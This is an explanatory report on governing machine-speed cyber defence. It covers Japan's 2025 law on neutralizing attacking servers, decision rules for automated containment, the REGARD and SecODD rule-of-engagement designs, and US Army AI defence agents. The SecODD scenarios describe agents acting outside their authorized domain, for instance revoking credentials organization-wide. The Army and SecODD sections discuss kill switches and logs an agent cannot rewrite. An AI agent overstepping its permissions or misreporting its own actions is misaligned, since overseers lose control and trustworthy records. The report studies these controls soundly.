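*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) focuses on energy systems and finds that current policy lacks important safeguards for autonomous defenses with effects across borders. It proposes limits on autonomy, explicit thresholds for human intervention, records that others can audit, and coordination between countries. In the power company case, a sensible threshold for human intervention would be the step from filtering traffic to entering the server. Coordination could include obtaining B's consent in advance. These are policy proposals, and a good audit record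 would not make an unlawful shutdown lawful.

### Which standing orders could be lawful

A could lawfully order its software to filter hostile traffic on networks under its control. It could also order the software to disable servers in countries that had consented, provided the order matched the terms of the consent and did not infringe a third state's rights. Officials can settle the conditions for both orders before an attack, and the software can largely check them during one.

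A narrower order could work against C if C's government were running a continuing campaign from servers on its own territory. Officials would first have to establish C's responsibility, call on it to stop, study the servers and choose a temporary, proportionate response. They could then let the software disable a listed server for an hour when it next flooded the power company, if they had given C notice or had good evidence that the next flood would require an urgent response. The order would cover only known servers and should lapse when the campaign ends.

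Necessity is a poor basis for a general order. Software could filter the flood, prepare a shutdown and alert a duty officer if the company was losing control of its equipment. A fully automatic shutdown might be defensible for one carefully studied emergency, if filtering had failed and A knew what else the server did. A would have to prove all of this afterwards.

The minister's original order, to disable any server anywhere that floods a power company, is much too broad if sovereignty is a rule. On the British view that it is not, some of the shutdowns might be lawful because their effects were minor. The order would still be unsafe, because software that cannot distinguish a rented server from an ambulance dispatcher's cannot keep the effects minor. An order to respond automatically with destructive force would be harder to defend, even in the all-out attack that Margulies describes, because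 the software would have to distinguish that attack from every lesser one before anyone could correct a mistake.

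## Japan's 2025 law on entering and disabling attacking servers

On May 16, 2025, Japan's parliament passed legislation that lets the police and the Self-Defense Forces, the country's military, break into a server used in a cyberattack and disable it. The government calls the policy "active cyber defense" and the disabling "neutralization". An independent commission must normally approve the action first, but in urgent cases officials may act and notify the commission afterwards.

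The legislation consists of two acts. One requires infrastructure companies to report attacks and lets the government analyze communications data. The other amends older laws. Its changes to the laws on police duties and the Self-Defense Forces grant the power to enter servers.

### Why Japan needed a statute

Without the 2025 law, officials who entered an attacker's server might have committed a crime under Japan's law against unauthorized access. The technology blogger Jxck (2026) explains in *「能動的サイバー防御」と「サイバー対処能力強化法」は何であって・何でないか* that the Diet specified when officials may enter a server as part of their duties, rather than changing the unauthorized access law.

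Jxck attributes some of the interest in such a power to a 2024 US operation that deleted malware from privately owned routers hijacked by Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group. Japan had also suffered serious attacks, including ransomware at the port of Nagoya and a breach at its space agency. The country's December 2022 national security strategy had promised active cyber defense against serious attacks that fall short of an armed attack.

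Finding the server raises a second legal problem because the government may have to examine traffic between people it does not suspect, and Japan's constitution guarantees the secrecy of communications. The Diet therefore had to decide which traffic officials could examine without consent.

### How the police would disable a server

Suppose malware at a Japanese power company takes orders from a server abroad, which also hosts an unrelated business's website.

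Officials first have to find the server. The law lets the government obtain traffic data by agreement with a company, such as a power company, or without consent under certain conditions. According to Jxck, collection without consent covers IP addresses and other metadata but not everything in a message, and traffic that stays within Japan cannot be collected. Under an agreement, the person at the other end of the connection need not consent and may never find out. These powers start in autumn 2027. Until then, officials depend on other sources, such as reports from infrastructure companies.

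Because the server is abroad, the National Security Council, which the prime minister chairs, then considers a response policy. The council's guidelines, *アクセス・無害化措置の運用に関する指針* (2025), describe the typical case as a campaign in which one attacker repeatedly targets particular organizations or sectors with particular methods and infrastructure. Within the response policy, the National Cybersecurity Office decides what the police and the military will each do.

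A response policy resembles pre-authorization in that ministers consider a whole campaign before officials act against individual servers. But it does not replace the later approvals, because the guidelines require the police and the military to follow the statutory procedure when they carry out a measure.

The police handle most cases, including those involving foreign servers. Their power comes from a new Article 6-2 of the Police Duties Execution Act, set out in the Cabinet Secretariat's bill, *重要電子計算機に対する不正な行為による被害の防止に関する法律の施行に伴う関係法律の整備等に関する法律*. The council's guidelines, issued after the law passed, cite the same paragraphs for the main approvals.

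Under Article 6-2, the head of the National Police Agency designates officers who have the necessary knowledge and ability. A designated officer may act after finding traffic or data that is being used in an attack, or that the officer suspects is being used in one. The need to act must also be urgent because inaction could cause serious harm to life, body or property.

If the server is abroad, only officers of the national agency may act, and they must consult the foreign minister first. The same rule applies unless they have good reason to believe that the server is in Japan.

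The officer then asks the commission for approval and attaches the result of the consultation. According to the Straits Times' *Pre-emptive cybersecurity laws enforced in Japan amid rising threats*, a Kyodo news agency report, the body is called the Japan Active Cyber Defence Oversight Commission and is headed by Hiroko Kondo, a former chief of the Sapporo High Court. The commission must approve the request if it finds it appropriate under the rules on harm, permitted measures and foreign servers.

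The officer does not need a warrant, unlike the FBI in its malware removals. Japanese police may already act immediately against certain dangers, for example by disarming a knife attacker. Jxck explains that neutralization belongs to the same legal category, immediate enforcement.

With approval, the officer may order the server's administrator to remove the malicious data or may enter the server and remove it. ＠IT's *政府が「攻撃元サーバ」に踏み込む* (2026) cites deleting malware and changing settings to lock out the attacker as examples of neutralization, and says the term does not mean destroying the server. The officer must not needlessly disrupt legitimate business, which here would include the unrelated website.

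An officer who enters the server must notify its administrator without delay afterwards, unless doing so would interfere with preventing harm or the administrator's whereabouts are unknown. The minister responsible for the police reports the action to the National Security Council.

### When the military takes part

Article 81-3 of the Self-Defense Forces Act lets the prime minister order military units to help protect important computers from a highly organized and planned attack by someone outside Japan. Three conditions apply:

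- The attack is likely to cause a disruption that is hard to reverse and that would seriously damage national security or public safety.
- The military has special technology or information that is indispensable for preventing it.
- The National Public Safety Commission, which oversees the police, has requested or agreed to the military's involvement.

The units must work jointly with the police. Article 95-4 separately lets the military protect its own computers, and those of US forces in Japan if those forces ask and the defense minister considers it necessary. Changes to Articles 89 and 92 extend the new powers to military operations to maintain public order and to defend the country.

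An order under Article 81-3 is closer to a pre-authorization than anything in the police law. It must specify the attacks it covers, the computers to protect, the measures to take and how long they may last. It can also cover later attacks of the same kind by the same attacker. The prime minister must end the order early if it becomes unnecessary.

The law does not expressly require an order to name the servers that the units may enter. An order could therefore specify the trigger and the permitted actions but not where those actions may take effect. Article 91-3 limits this freedom by applying the police rules to the units. They must still consult the foreign minister about servers abroad and obtain the oversight commission's approval, unless the case is urgent.

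### What the urgency exception leaves in place

Article 6-2 lets officers act without the commission's prior approval when there is a particular reason they have no time to obtain it. The article's main example is a server that is already sending traffic that disrupts, or could disrupt, an important computer, a category that includes government and infrastructure systems. The officer must notify the commission promptly afterward. The commission then checks whether the action was proper and, if necessary, recommends that the head of the force concerned make changes.

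The exception waives less than it might seem to:

| Requirement | Source | In an urgent case |
|---|---|---|
| Response policy for a server abroad | Council guidelines | No exception stated |
| Finding of serious harm and urgent need | Article 6-2, paragraph 2 | Still required |
| Consultation with the foreign minister for a server abroad | Article 6-2, paragraph 3 | Still required |
| Commission's approval | Article 6-2, paragraph 4 | Notice afterwards instead |
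| Command by senior police or the defense minister | Article 6-2, paragraph 11, as adapted for the military | Still required |

The foreign minister's role matters in most cases, since a survey cited by NLI Research Institute (2025), a Japanese think tank, found that 99.4 percent of cyberattacks came from abroad. In the power company example, the officer could proceed without the commission but would still need the result of the consultation with the foreign minister before accessing the server. US Directive 20 also had an emergency power, but it let an agency head decide without the president's approval.

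The officer could act faster against a server in Japan, because the officer would not have to consult the foreign minister and the National Security Council would consider the case only if officials thought it involved national security. However, the government is not allowed to collect traffic that stays within Japan, so it would have more trouble spotting a domestic server that was attacking a domestic company.

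### Whether software could act under the exception

Part of the urgency exception would suit an automated trigger. Software can recognize a flood of traffic from a particular server to a particular power company, and could send a command that officials had prepared and tested.

The rest of Article 6-2 gives the power to a designated officer, who must find that serious harm is possible, that the need is urgent and that there is no time to ask the commission. The officer also acts under a superior's command. If software disabled an attacking server while nobody was watching, no officer would have made those findings about that attack.

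The government could argue that the officer made the required judgments earlier, when choosing the trigger. Article 6-2 neither mentions nor forbids automation, and the argument would be strongest for a prepared response to one known server. The article requires consultation with the foreign minister beforehand but sets no minimum interval, so officials could have consulted the minister about that server a week earlier. But whether there is time to seek approval depends on the circumstances of the attack, so the more natural reading is that an officer must decide during the attack and may then use software to carry out the decision.

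A general order to disable any attacking server would be much harder to justify. The National Police Agency's *規制の事前評価書（簡素化 C）* (2025), which assesses the agency's power to give orders to administrators, explained that the people it might order to act, and what it would tell them to do, would vary greatly with the scale and type of attack. The agency gave this as a reason it could assess the rule only to a limited extent in advance. The same variation would make it difficult to write one trigger and one response for every server.

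The government has also been cautious about automation inside companies' own networks. On November 5, 2026, the National Cybersecurity Office advised businesses to have a person supervise AI analysis and automated responses, because of false alarms and possible disruption to their work, according to ＠IT's *「対策済み」と言い切るには早い* (2026).

### The legal basis for acting abroad

Disabling a server in another country may still violate international law even if Japanese law permits it. Neither Article 6-2 nor Article 81-3 specifies a justification under international law or requires the other country's consent. The consultation with the foreign minister lets the government consider both before acting.

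NLI Research Institute sees an element of self-defense in the system, since the military would respond in an emergency. Self-defense might justify responding to an attack serious enough to count as an armed attack, but the 2022 strategy introduced active cyber defense mainly for attacks below that threshold. For those, Japan would need to meet the stricter conditions of another legal ground, such as necessity or countermeasures.

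Article 6-2 is easier to satisfy than a plea of necessity under international law, because it permits measures that are "normally" necessary to prevent harm, while the plea requires that there be no other way. If the power company could stop the malware by blocking the server's address, disabling the server might comply with Article 6-2 but still breach Japan's obligations to the country where the server is located.

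### The first request

The Straits Times reports that the police and military powers both came into force on October 1, 2026. ＠IT gives that date only for the military powers and reports that the police provision was due to take effect by November. Jxck, writing on November 18, treats both as in force since October 1.

The first public test came within weeks, on October 24, when GMO Internet asked the government to use active cyber defense against hackers who had broken into a cloud service that customers rented for automated currency trading. GMO wanted its case to be the first use of the new power. MyNavi News's *能動的サイバー防御とは？* (2026) reports that the attack might have affected 26,739 servers and that some customers found trades in their accounts that they had not made. The attackers demanded money and threatened further attacks.

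An unnamed government official said the attack was a problem for an individual company and fell outside the scheme, according to MyNavi News's *ＧＭＯが能動的サイバー防御を要請* (2026). Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara would not say whether the government had acted, because doing so could reveal its response to the attackers. A first use has therefore not been publicly confirmed.

The official's answer is narrower than the police provision, Article 6-2, which covers serious harm to property and does not limit the police to protecting infrastructure. Unauthorized trades in customers' accounts might qualify if the losses were serious enough, but officials would still have to identify a server whose removal would prevent further harm. GMO's status matters more for the military, which may act under Article 81-3 only to protect computers that the law classifies as important.

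Jxck objects to making a request at all, arguing that a victim of crime reports it to the police but does not tell them to search a house or set up roadblocks, and that the same should apply here. GMO's chief executive, Masatoshi Kumagai, acknowledged that the decision belonged to the government but asked it to consider the effect on people's savings as well as whether a company ran infrastructure.

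The case also drew attention to the government's lack of experience. The unnamed official said it was unknown how far the police and military could neutralize an attacker. The head of a telecommunications company compared the situation to a patient with stage 4 cancer arriving while the doctors were still in training. Ichida (2026), a Keio University working paper, had anticipated concerns about Japan's capability after the law took effect.

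### Objections to the law

The privacy objection is more about the traffic data than about disabling servers. Jiji Press's *Japan to Begin Active Cyber Defense Operations in Oct* (2026) reports concerns that peacetime monitoring could violate the constitutional secrecy of communications. Kihara replied that officials would analyze only "mechanical data" and that an independent committee would supervise them.

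This is a partial answer because, although leaving out the substance of messages protects a good deal of privacy, IP addresses can still reveal who is communicating with whom. The limits could also change. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *国内で完結する通信を分析対象にするか「これから検討」* (2026) reports that members of the ruling camp have already proposed adding traffic that stays within Japan, and that the cybersecurity minister, Toshiharu Furukawa, said on November 10 that the government was about to start studying the idea. Four days earlier, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had told him to consider amending the law, according to Jiji Press's *政府、強制遮断の検討加速* (2026). The government had not yet begun collecting the traffic the original law covers.

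Others object that the policy is offensive. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan’s New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture* raises questions about oversight and international repercussions. TV Asahi's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始* (2026) reports that a senior official compared the power to the ability to strike enemy bases, which gives critics some support. The comparison exaggerates what Article 6-2 permits, since deleting a malicious program is much less destructive than bombing a base. But in both cases Japan would be acting on another country's territory, possibly before the attack had done any damage.

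Secrecy makes these objections harder to resolve. The commission can review an urgent action and the National Security Council receives a report, but if the government does not disclose its operations, outsiders can't judge how often officials bypass prior approval or disrupt an innocent business. Kihara's reason for silence is sound while an attacker is still active, but it would not prevent the government from publishing annual totals later.

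## Rules of engagement written into defensive software

A hospital can disconnect one of its own laptops without a warrant, permission from a commission or a foreign government's consent. It only has to decide which responses its software may carry out without human approval. Organizations have long made such decisions, and NIST (2007), the US standards agency, already described systems that detect and stop intrusions as essential to the security of nearly every organization. The difficulty is writing limits that software can apply.

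### The NSA's on/off switch

*Active Cyber Defense: A Vision for Real-Time Cyber Defense*, by Herring and Willett of the NSA's Information Assurance Directorate, dates from around 2014. It calls for many separate security products to exchange standard messages, so that a detection in Hawaii could lead to a response in Europe.

The response had to come in "cyber-relevant time", a deliberately vague term. It means nanoseconds to microseconds when two programs compete for control of one computer, and seconds to minutes when a live operator is typing commands, which might give a person on duty time to approve a response.

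Their main design principle was that responses should be automatable but not inherently automatic. They compared this to a plane's autopilot, which the pilot chooses to use. Operators can switch the automation on for responses they trust and off where they can't risk an automatic change, in which case the system queues its recommendations for approval. The system would not override the owner of a computer.

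One early example, SHARKSEER, combined commercial products at the edge of military networks. It looked for known malware and for suspicious behavior by programs or people. It could only block traffic or let it through, so its operators had few permissions to define.

Herring and Willett expected conflicts, such as those between national policy and local operational needs, but left open how to resolve them in real time.

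### Sorting responses by regret

In 2014 the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security started Integrated Adaptive Cyber Defense (IACD), which the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory carried out. The project aimed to turn an organization's written procedures into automated workflows, so that people would plan and approve responses instead of carrying out each one. In 2017 the laboratory and a financial industry group announced that they were putting the approach into use (Johns Hopkins APL, *APL, FS-ISAC Operationalize the Integrated Adaptive Cyber Defense Framework*, 2017).

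Watson and Hancock (2018), in *Low-Regret Response Actions*, sorted responses by their benefit and by the regret they might cause, meaning the disruption to the organization's work:

| | Low regret | High regret |
|---|---|---|
| **High benefit** | Automate. The risk is well understood, and security products often do this already | Keep people in charge, automate the information they need, and protect the system in the meantime |
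| **Low benefit** | The best place to add automation, even though nobody has confirmed the risk | Investigate until the response fits another category |

The low-benefit, low-regret category allows automation on weak evidence because the response is harmless even if the alarm was false.

*Applying "Low-Regret" Methodology for Response to Indicators* (Frick, 2021) turned this into a procedure for indicators of compromise, which are internet addresses, websites or files linked to an attack. The software discards false positives and indicators that existing tools already block. If an indicator is on a list of resources that the organization relies on, an analyst reviews it. The software checks whether anyone in the organization has ever used the others, and blocks those that nobody has. Any remaining indicators go through further checks, and an analyst reviews the ones that software can't settle.

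In pilot projects, up to 99 percent of the indicators that were not false positives met the never-used test. This figure measures how much work software could take over, not how many attacks it stopped. Blocking a website that nobody has visited is unlikely to disrupt anything, but it may not prevent anything either. An attacker who works through a popular service avoids the automatic block, because the organization probably uses that service too.

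### When to act without asking

The trade-off between benefit and regret can be written as a simple rule. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is a real attack. If the attack is real, waiting for a person causes an extra loss, *D*. If the alert is false, acting at once has a cost, *C*. On average, waiting costs *p* × *D* and acting costs (1 − *p*) × *C*. Software should therefore act without asking when

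*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *D*). DARPA's 2016 contestants faced a similar choice when a patch took a service offline.

*D* is only the loss caused by the delay. If an attack would do the same damage whether the response came now or in half an hour, *D* is zero and there is no reason not to ask. Caiazzi, Iannucci and colleagues observe in *From attack trees to timed stochastic games* that most model-based approaches to intrusion response leave out the time that attacks and defenses take. Models that leave out this time cannot be used to estimate *D*.

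Suppose, for illustration, that it takes 30 minutes to reach someone who can approve an isolation. The laptop belongs to an office worker, and the server handles a hospital's medication orders.

| | Laptop | Hospital server |
|---|---|---|
| Extra loss if a real attack continues for 30 minutes (*D*) | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost of isolating the machine by mistake (*C*) | $200 | $800,000 |
| Act without asking if *p* is above | about 2% | 80% |

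If an alert has a 50 percent chance of being real, waiting costs an average of $5,000 for the laptop and acting costs $100, so the software should isolate it. For the server, waiting costs $100,000 and acting costs $400,000, so the software should request approval. Delay costs more for the server than for the laptop, but wrongly isolating the server costs far more than delay. The cost of that mistake has to include possible harm to patients. A hospital that is unwilling to put a price on that harm could require approval every time.

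The rule assumes that a person with time to look will decide correctly. A tired analyst who approves every request would isolate the same healthy machines half an hour later, which weakens the case for asking for approval.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 99 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless events. The table shows illustrative results for 10,000 events.

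| Real attacks | Correct alerts | False alerts | Chance that an alert is real | Laptop | Server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 990 | 90 | 92% | Isolate | Isolate |
| 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% | Isolate | Ask |
| 10 | About 10 | About 100 | 9% | Isolate | Ask |
| 1 | About 1 | About 100 | 1% | Ask | Ask |

The detector is equally accurate in every row. In the last row, about 99 of every 100 isolations would be mistakes, and an automatic response is no longer justified even for the laptop. Defensive software may therefore look much better in an exercise full of simulated attacks than it would on an ordinary day.

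### REGARD's check on planned actions

A defender still has to turn such decisions into instructions. *REGARD* (Panigrahi, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that checks an automated defense's planned actions before it takes them. Researchers at Mississippi State University and Argonne National Laboratory built REGARD, short for Rules of Engagement for Automated Cyber Defense, to sit between the planning and execution stages of a defensive agent that also monitors a system and analyzes threats.

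For each planned action, REGARD receives the action, its source and its target. It compares them with rules written by a "domain expert", someone who knows the organization's business and its security needs. A typical rule specifies:

- the source it applies to, such as a username or an internet address
- the type of action, such as creating, reading, changing or deleting something
- the part of the system the action would affect
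- whether to allow the action, deny it, or allow it and log it
- what to do instead if the rule denies it.

If no rule matches an action, REGARD denies it. This keeps the defense from doing anything its operators did not foresee, but denial is not always the cautious choice. If the agent plans a sensible response to a new attack but no rule covers that response, the attack continues. In terms of the decision rule, denying by default treats the loss from delay as zero. Panigrahi and colleagues consider their approach more secure than listing only forbidden actions, though they acknowledge that it makes more work for the expert.

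When several rules match, REGARD applies the most restrictive one. In the paper's example, one rule forbids deleting anything in the folder for all users, and another permits deletions in the administrator's subfolder. If the agent plans to delete something in the subfolder, both rules match and REGARD denies the deletion. This answers the question that Herring and Willett left open, but it means an expert can't make an exception to a broad ban by adding a narrow permission and has to rewrite the ban. A forgotten ban could also block a response that the organization was counting on.

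The design calls for three classes of action: those the software may take by itself, those that need a person's confirmation, and those it must never take. However, the sample rule format has no setting for confirmation. The researchers suggest that an administrator could give input through REGARD's web page, but they don't demonstrate this.

### What REGARD's demonstrations showed

Panigrahi and colleagues worked through two rules for a website and two for a network, with one planned action for each rule:

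| Planned action | Result |
|---|---|
| Let an outside address delete the website's product pages | Denied |
| Let the same address read a page in the administrators' section | Denied |
| Let it connect to a server that looks up internet addresses | Denied |
| Let it add a firewall rule | Denied |

The researchers then ran the third case in code, and it produced the expected denial, which shows that the basic matching works. They did not test an allowed action, a request for confirmation or a conflict between rules, and they did not measure REGARD's speed or try it against an attack. The four cases also look more like ordinary access control than incident response. None of them involves isolating an infected machine, where it is hardest to balance the harm from a mistake against the harm from delay.

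The firewall rule in the published code is missing its instruction to deny and lists the wrong address. If the planned firewall change had reached this code, no rule would have matched, and REGARD would have denied the change by default. The result would have looked correct, because a test in which every expected answer is a denial can't show whether a rule works.

REGARD's basic rules also leave out the circumstances. A rule that allows isolating a server on a quiet night, when that may be reasonable, also allows it during a data migration, when it may be disastrous, because the action, source and target are the same. Optional custom code can handle more complex rules, but the demonstrations don't use it.

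### SecODD's authorized domain

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, make the circumstances part of the permission. They borrow the idea of an operational design domain from the regulation of self-driving cars, where it means the conditions in which a car may drive itself, such as particular roads or weather. For a defensive agent, the domain is a set of permitted combinations:

authorized domain ⊆ assets × times × data sensitivity × responses

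An agent might have permission to isolate a test computer during normal operation but not during a migration. In the paper's example, it may never revoke credentials across the whole organization by itself. Its permissions can expand in specified circumstances. For instance, the agent might temporarily be allowed to isolate a production machine if there is strong evidence of ransomware and a recent check has confirmed that the system's components are trustworthy.

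The agent is always in one of four states. In the advisory state, it proposes actions and a person approves them. In the reversible state, it acts by itself if it can undo the action within a set time. In the high-impact state, it takes serious actions that people have authorized in advance and must review afterwards. In the halt state, it stops and keeps only minimal powers.

Kang and colleagues would permit autonomous action only if it meets four conditions:

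| Condition | What the organization needs | How an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | A dated version of the domain and a list of forbidden actions | Compare the action with the domain |
| Interruptible | A qualified person who can understand and override an action in time, and two independent ways to halt the agent | Check that 95 percent of overrides fall within the time limit, and test the channels |
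| Recoverable | A rehearsed way to undo reversible actions, and a fallback for high-impact ones | Check rehearsal results and recovery times |
| Reconstructable | Logs that the agent can't rewrite, covering its inputs, software versions, commands and overrides | Check that at least 95 percent of the required records are available |

The percentages are defaults that an operator can change. The organization would also need independent testing, prompt safety updates, and incident reports after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days. Meeting these requirements would be evidence of due care but would not guarantee legal immunity. Requiring two ways to halt the agent goes further than a single control such as the kill switch in the US Army's Project Griffin.

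To make "interruptible" measurable, the paper defines an intervention probability, *P*, which is the chance that a qualified person could override the agent within the time limit. It then combines *P* with two yes-or-no questions in a score for the organization's accountability:

score = α × (1 if the action was outside the domain) + β × (1 − *P*) + γ × (1 if a due-care requirement failed)

Policymakers would choose the weights α, β and γ. The score is meant to guide an investigation, not to calculate damages.

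SecODD requires two people to approve high-impact actions that affect identities or customer-facing systems. The paper's second scenario suggests that they would approve each action as it comes up, in which case the response would no longer run at machine speed.

### Two invented incidents

The evidence for SecODD consists of two scenarios. In the first, an agent sees many files being renamed on an important server and mistakes an approved migration for ransomware. It disconnects the server and freezes the account that the server's software uses. According to the paper's audit, the action fell outside the domain because nobody had given the agent the migration schedule, but the organization met the other requirements. Kang and colleagues recommend returning the agent to the advisory state when it lacks such information, and requiring two independent signs of ransomware.

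In the second scenario, a clock drifts after maintenance and employees' one-time passcodes stop working. The agent mistakes the failed logins for an attack with stolen passwords and revokes credentials across the organization. This action is also outside the domain, and the agent seeks human help only after acting. The recommended remedy is to remove that power and let the agent use milder responses, such as limiting login attempts.

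These scenarios show how an audit might proceed, but the passes and failures follow from the facts the researchers assumed. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the results are not measurements from a working security team, and that the thresholds and weights need calibration with real data.

The first scenario also shows that the categories are hard to apply. The paper treats the agent's actions as reversible, but elsewhere it gives freezing an account on a critical system as an example of a high-impact action. If the agent's actions were classified as high-impact, the organization might have needed approval from two people and could have failed another part of the audit.

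### Automatic containment in commercial software

Commercial products already isolate machines and suspend accounts without human approval. Microsoft's Defender security software has a feature called automatic attack disruption, which combines signals from devices, accounts, email and applications to identify an attack and the machines and accounts the attacker is using. It can then block a device's communications, isolate the device from most of the network, or disable a user's account. A milder response leaves the account active but keeps other protected devices from accepting its connections.

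Microsoft chooses the triggers, and a customer accepts them by using the product. This differs from Herring and Willett's switch. Customers can exclude particular assets or require approval for actions on some groups of devices, but to opt out of the whole feature they must open a support case and explain why.

The company reports at least 99 percent confidence for these containment actions, based on real use. It defines confidence as precision, the share of detections that are correct, so the figure already accounts for how rare attacks are. At 99 percent, the software would pass the 80 percent threshold for the hospital server. But this is the vendor's own figure, and it is an average, so precision may be lower for some machines. Suppose Defender made 10,000 containments, of which 100 were mistakes. If 100 of the containments affected hospital servers and 30 of those were mistakes, Defender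 would be right about those servers only 70 percent of the time.

### Provoking a defender into cutting itself off

Herring and Willett warned that a clever adversary could turn poorly designed automation against its owner. Network Computing described a simple version in an old article about "shunning", or automatically blocking an address after it sends hostile traffic. The example involved the internet provider AOL:

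1. A company's software shuns any address that sends a certain kind of packet.
2. The packet needs no reply, so an attacker can forge the sender's address.
3. The attacker sends thousands of packets that appear to come from every address AOL owns.
4. The company blocks all of AOL's customers.

If defensive software automatically blocks the source addresses of suspicious traffic, an attacker can forge traffic from a company's customers and cut the company off from them without breaking into anything. Network Computing's *NIP Attacks in the Bud* therefore advised against blocking addresses on the basis of traffic that is easy to forge.

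Some defenses generate their own rules for recognizing attacks, and an attacker can manipulate this process. *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) examines systems that create signatures for new worms. In an allergy attack, the attacker feeds such a system misleading traffic until it produces a signature that also matches normal traffic. The defender's filters then block legitimate users. Even good human-written rules for using signatures may not prevent this, because the attacker has changed what the signatures match.

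An intruder inside a hospital could try something similar by renaming files on the medication server in a way that looks like ransomware. Requiring two signs of ransomware would make this harder, but an intruder with enough access might fake both.

Provocation also exposes a weakness in the decision rule. A high value of *p* may be accurate, since an attack is under way. But if the attacker only wants the server offline, isolating it prevents no loss and achieves the attacker's goal. *D* should therefore count only the damage that the response would prevent, which software may not be able to determine from the alert.

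### The shortcuts that Defender deleted

Automated protection can also fail without an attacker. On January 13, 2023, Microsoft distributed faulty updates to a Defender rule designed to stop macros (small programs in Office documents) from calling certain Windows functions. Woodgate (2023) explains in *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* that Defender wrongly matched other files and deleted them, mainly the shortcuts people use to open programs. The rule was separate from automatic attack disruption.

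Only customers who had set the rule to block lost shortcuts. For those who had left it in audit mode, the rule recorded matches without acting on them.

TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender update kills Start Menu shortcuts and program files on Windows* reports that a corrected update came a day later but did not restore what Defender had deleted. Microsoft published a recovery script that at first covered 33 popular programs. By January 23, the script's fifth version could recover more files, some from backup copies that Windows had kept. For other programs, users could run a repair function or recreate the shortcuts themselves.

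Losing a shortcut does little harm, and an estimate for a single computer might have put the cost of a mistake at a few dollars. But the same faulty rule reached many computers at once, so the mistakes were not independent. An IT department that can easily fix one computer may need days to fix thousands. A defender should therefore estimate the total cost across all the machines that could make the same mistake at once. Releasing updates to a few machines first can limit the damage from a faulty one, but a good record with earlier updates offers little protection.

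### Exclusion lists, time limits and undo

The most direct safeguard is an exclusion list of machines or accounts that the software must leave alone. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains how to exclude users, devices and internet addresses, and warns that exclusions weaken protection. The machines an organization most wants to exclude, such as a medication server, are often attackers' main targets, and an intruder who takes over an excluded machine can work from it without being automatically isolated. Requiring approval before a response is a compromise, because the software can still investigate and recommend what to do.

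Time limits keep a mistaken automatic response from lasting indefinitely. Network Computing recommended short blocks because internet providers reassign addresses, so the next person to use a blocked address may be innocent. Microsoft also limits how long an automatic isolation lasts. But a patient attacker can wait for the limit to expire, and one who wants to keep a service offline can trigger the block again. If each new alert extends the block, the time limit gives no protection against the second kind of attacker.

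Being able to undo automatic actions lets an organization correct mistakes sooner. Frick recommends building each automatic block so that staff can easily reverse it, and Microsoft lets staff release a contained device or user through a list of past actions. But someone has to notice the mistake and still have access to the controls. If the software has disabled the administrators' accounts, they may be unable to undo the action unless the organization has kept a separate emergency account.

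Some actions are also easier to undo than others. Reconnecting a server restores its network connection, but a patient may already have missed medication while it was offline. Quarantining a file is easier to reverse than deleting it, because quarantine keeps a copy. If Defender had quarantined the shortcuts in January 2023 instead of deleting them, Microsoft might have been able to restore them with a single command.

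## AI agents in US Army cyber defense in 2026

In August 2026 the US Army asked companies for AI agents that could defend its networks faster than people can. An AI agent is software, usually built on a large language model, that plans its own steps toward a goal and uses other software to carry them out. The Army wanted agents that could weigh alerts from many products and choose a response themselves, whereas Microsoft decides in advance what triggers a response in Defender. Army Cyber Command, which will run these agents, is also involved in a second program, whose agents would attack adversaries' networks.

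### Project Griffin

The defensive program, a pilot called Project Griffin, is meant to produce the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node, or IRON. The Army's sensors generate more data than its analysts can review, and attackers can exploit the resulting delay. Under the Army's call for solutions, excerpted in Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*, IRON would process security alerts in near real time, separate genuine threats from false positives, and respond when suspicious activity met a specified threshold.

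IRON would act through security tools such as Microsoft Defender and Tychon, a product for managing devices. According to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*, the agents' commands would at first cover seven functions, from temporary firewall blocks to patching vulnerabilities. The Army also wants IRON to be able to isolate machines. As long as these commands reach only the Army's part of the Pentagon network, they are internal defensive measures.

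Administrators must be able to set, adjust and audit the confidence thresholds that determine the level of response IRON may take. These thresholds should vary by machine, because under the decision rule for acting without asking, IRON should need much more confidence to isolate a server that a unit depends on than to isolate an office laptop.

The thresholds also depend on good detection. Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber advisor to the Secretary of the Army, said the Army's AI monitoring platform, Panoptic Junction, detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90 percent, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. If he meant that it catches 90 percent of attacks, the figure doesn't account for false alarms, so most automatic responses could still be wrong.

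The solicitation also calls for a "master kill switch" that stops pending autonomous actions at the higher response levels within seconds. Many actions, such as adding a firewall rule, can take effect before anyone uses the switch, so it is better at stopping a series of mistakes than at preventing the first one. The Army also wants an undo function for commands already sent. Undoing a firewall block is simple, but undoing a patch may require restoring old files and restarting the machine, and it brings back the vulnerability the patch fixed.

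IRON must create and update a service ticket for every action it takes. An agent that writes the only record of its actions could get that record wrong, which is why SecODD calls for logs that the agent can't rewrite. The Army could reduce this risk by comparing IRON's tickets with separate logs from the tools that carried out its commands.

In late October, the Army announced that it had chosen Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for an AI-enabled cybersecurity pilot, Harper (2026) reports in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*. The Army had received 108 submissions and narrowed them to ten companies before choosing the two. The pilot is worth a combined $2.6 million, and a World Wide Technology executive described the company's part as a prototype.

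The awards cover what Pugh called the "take action" element of Griffin. He described it as "an autonomous response within prescribed parameters of a human operator," according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*. This is a form of pre-authorization, though Pugh left open the possibility that the agent would work with a person.

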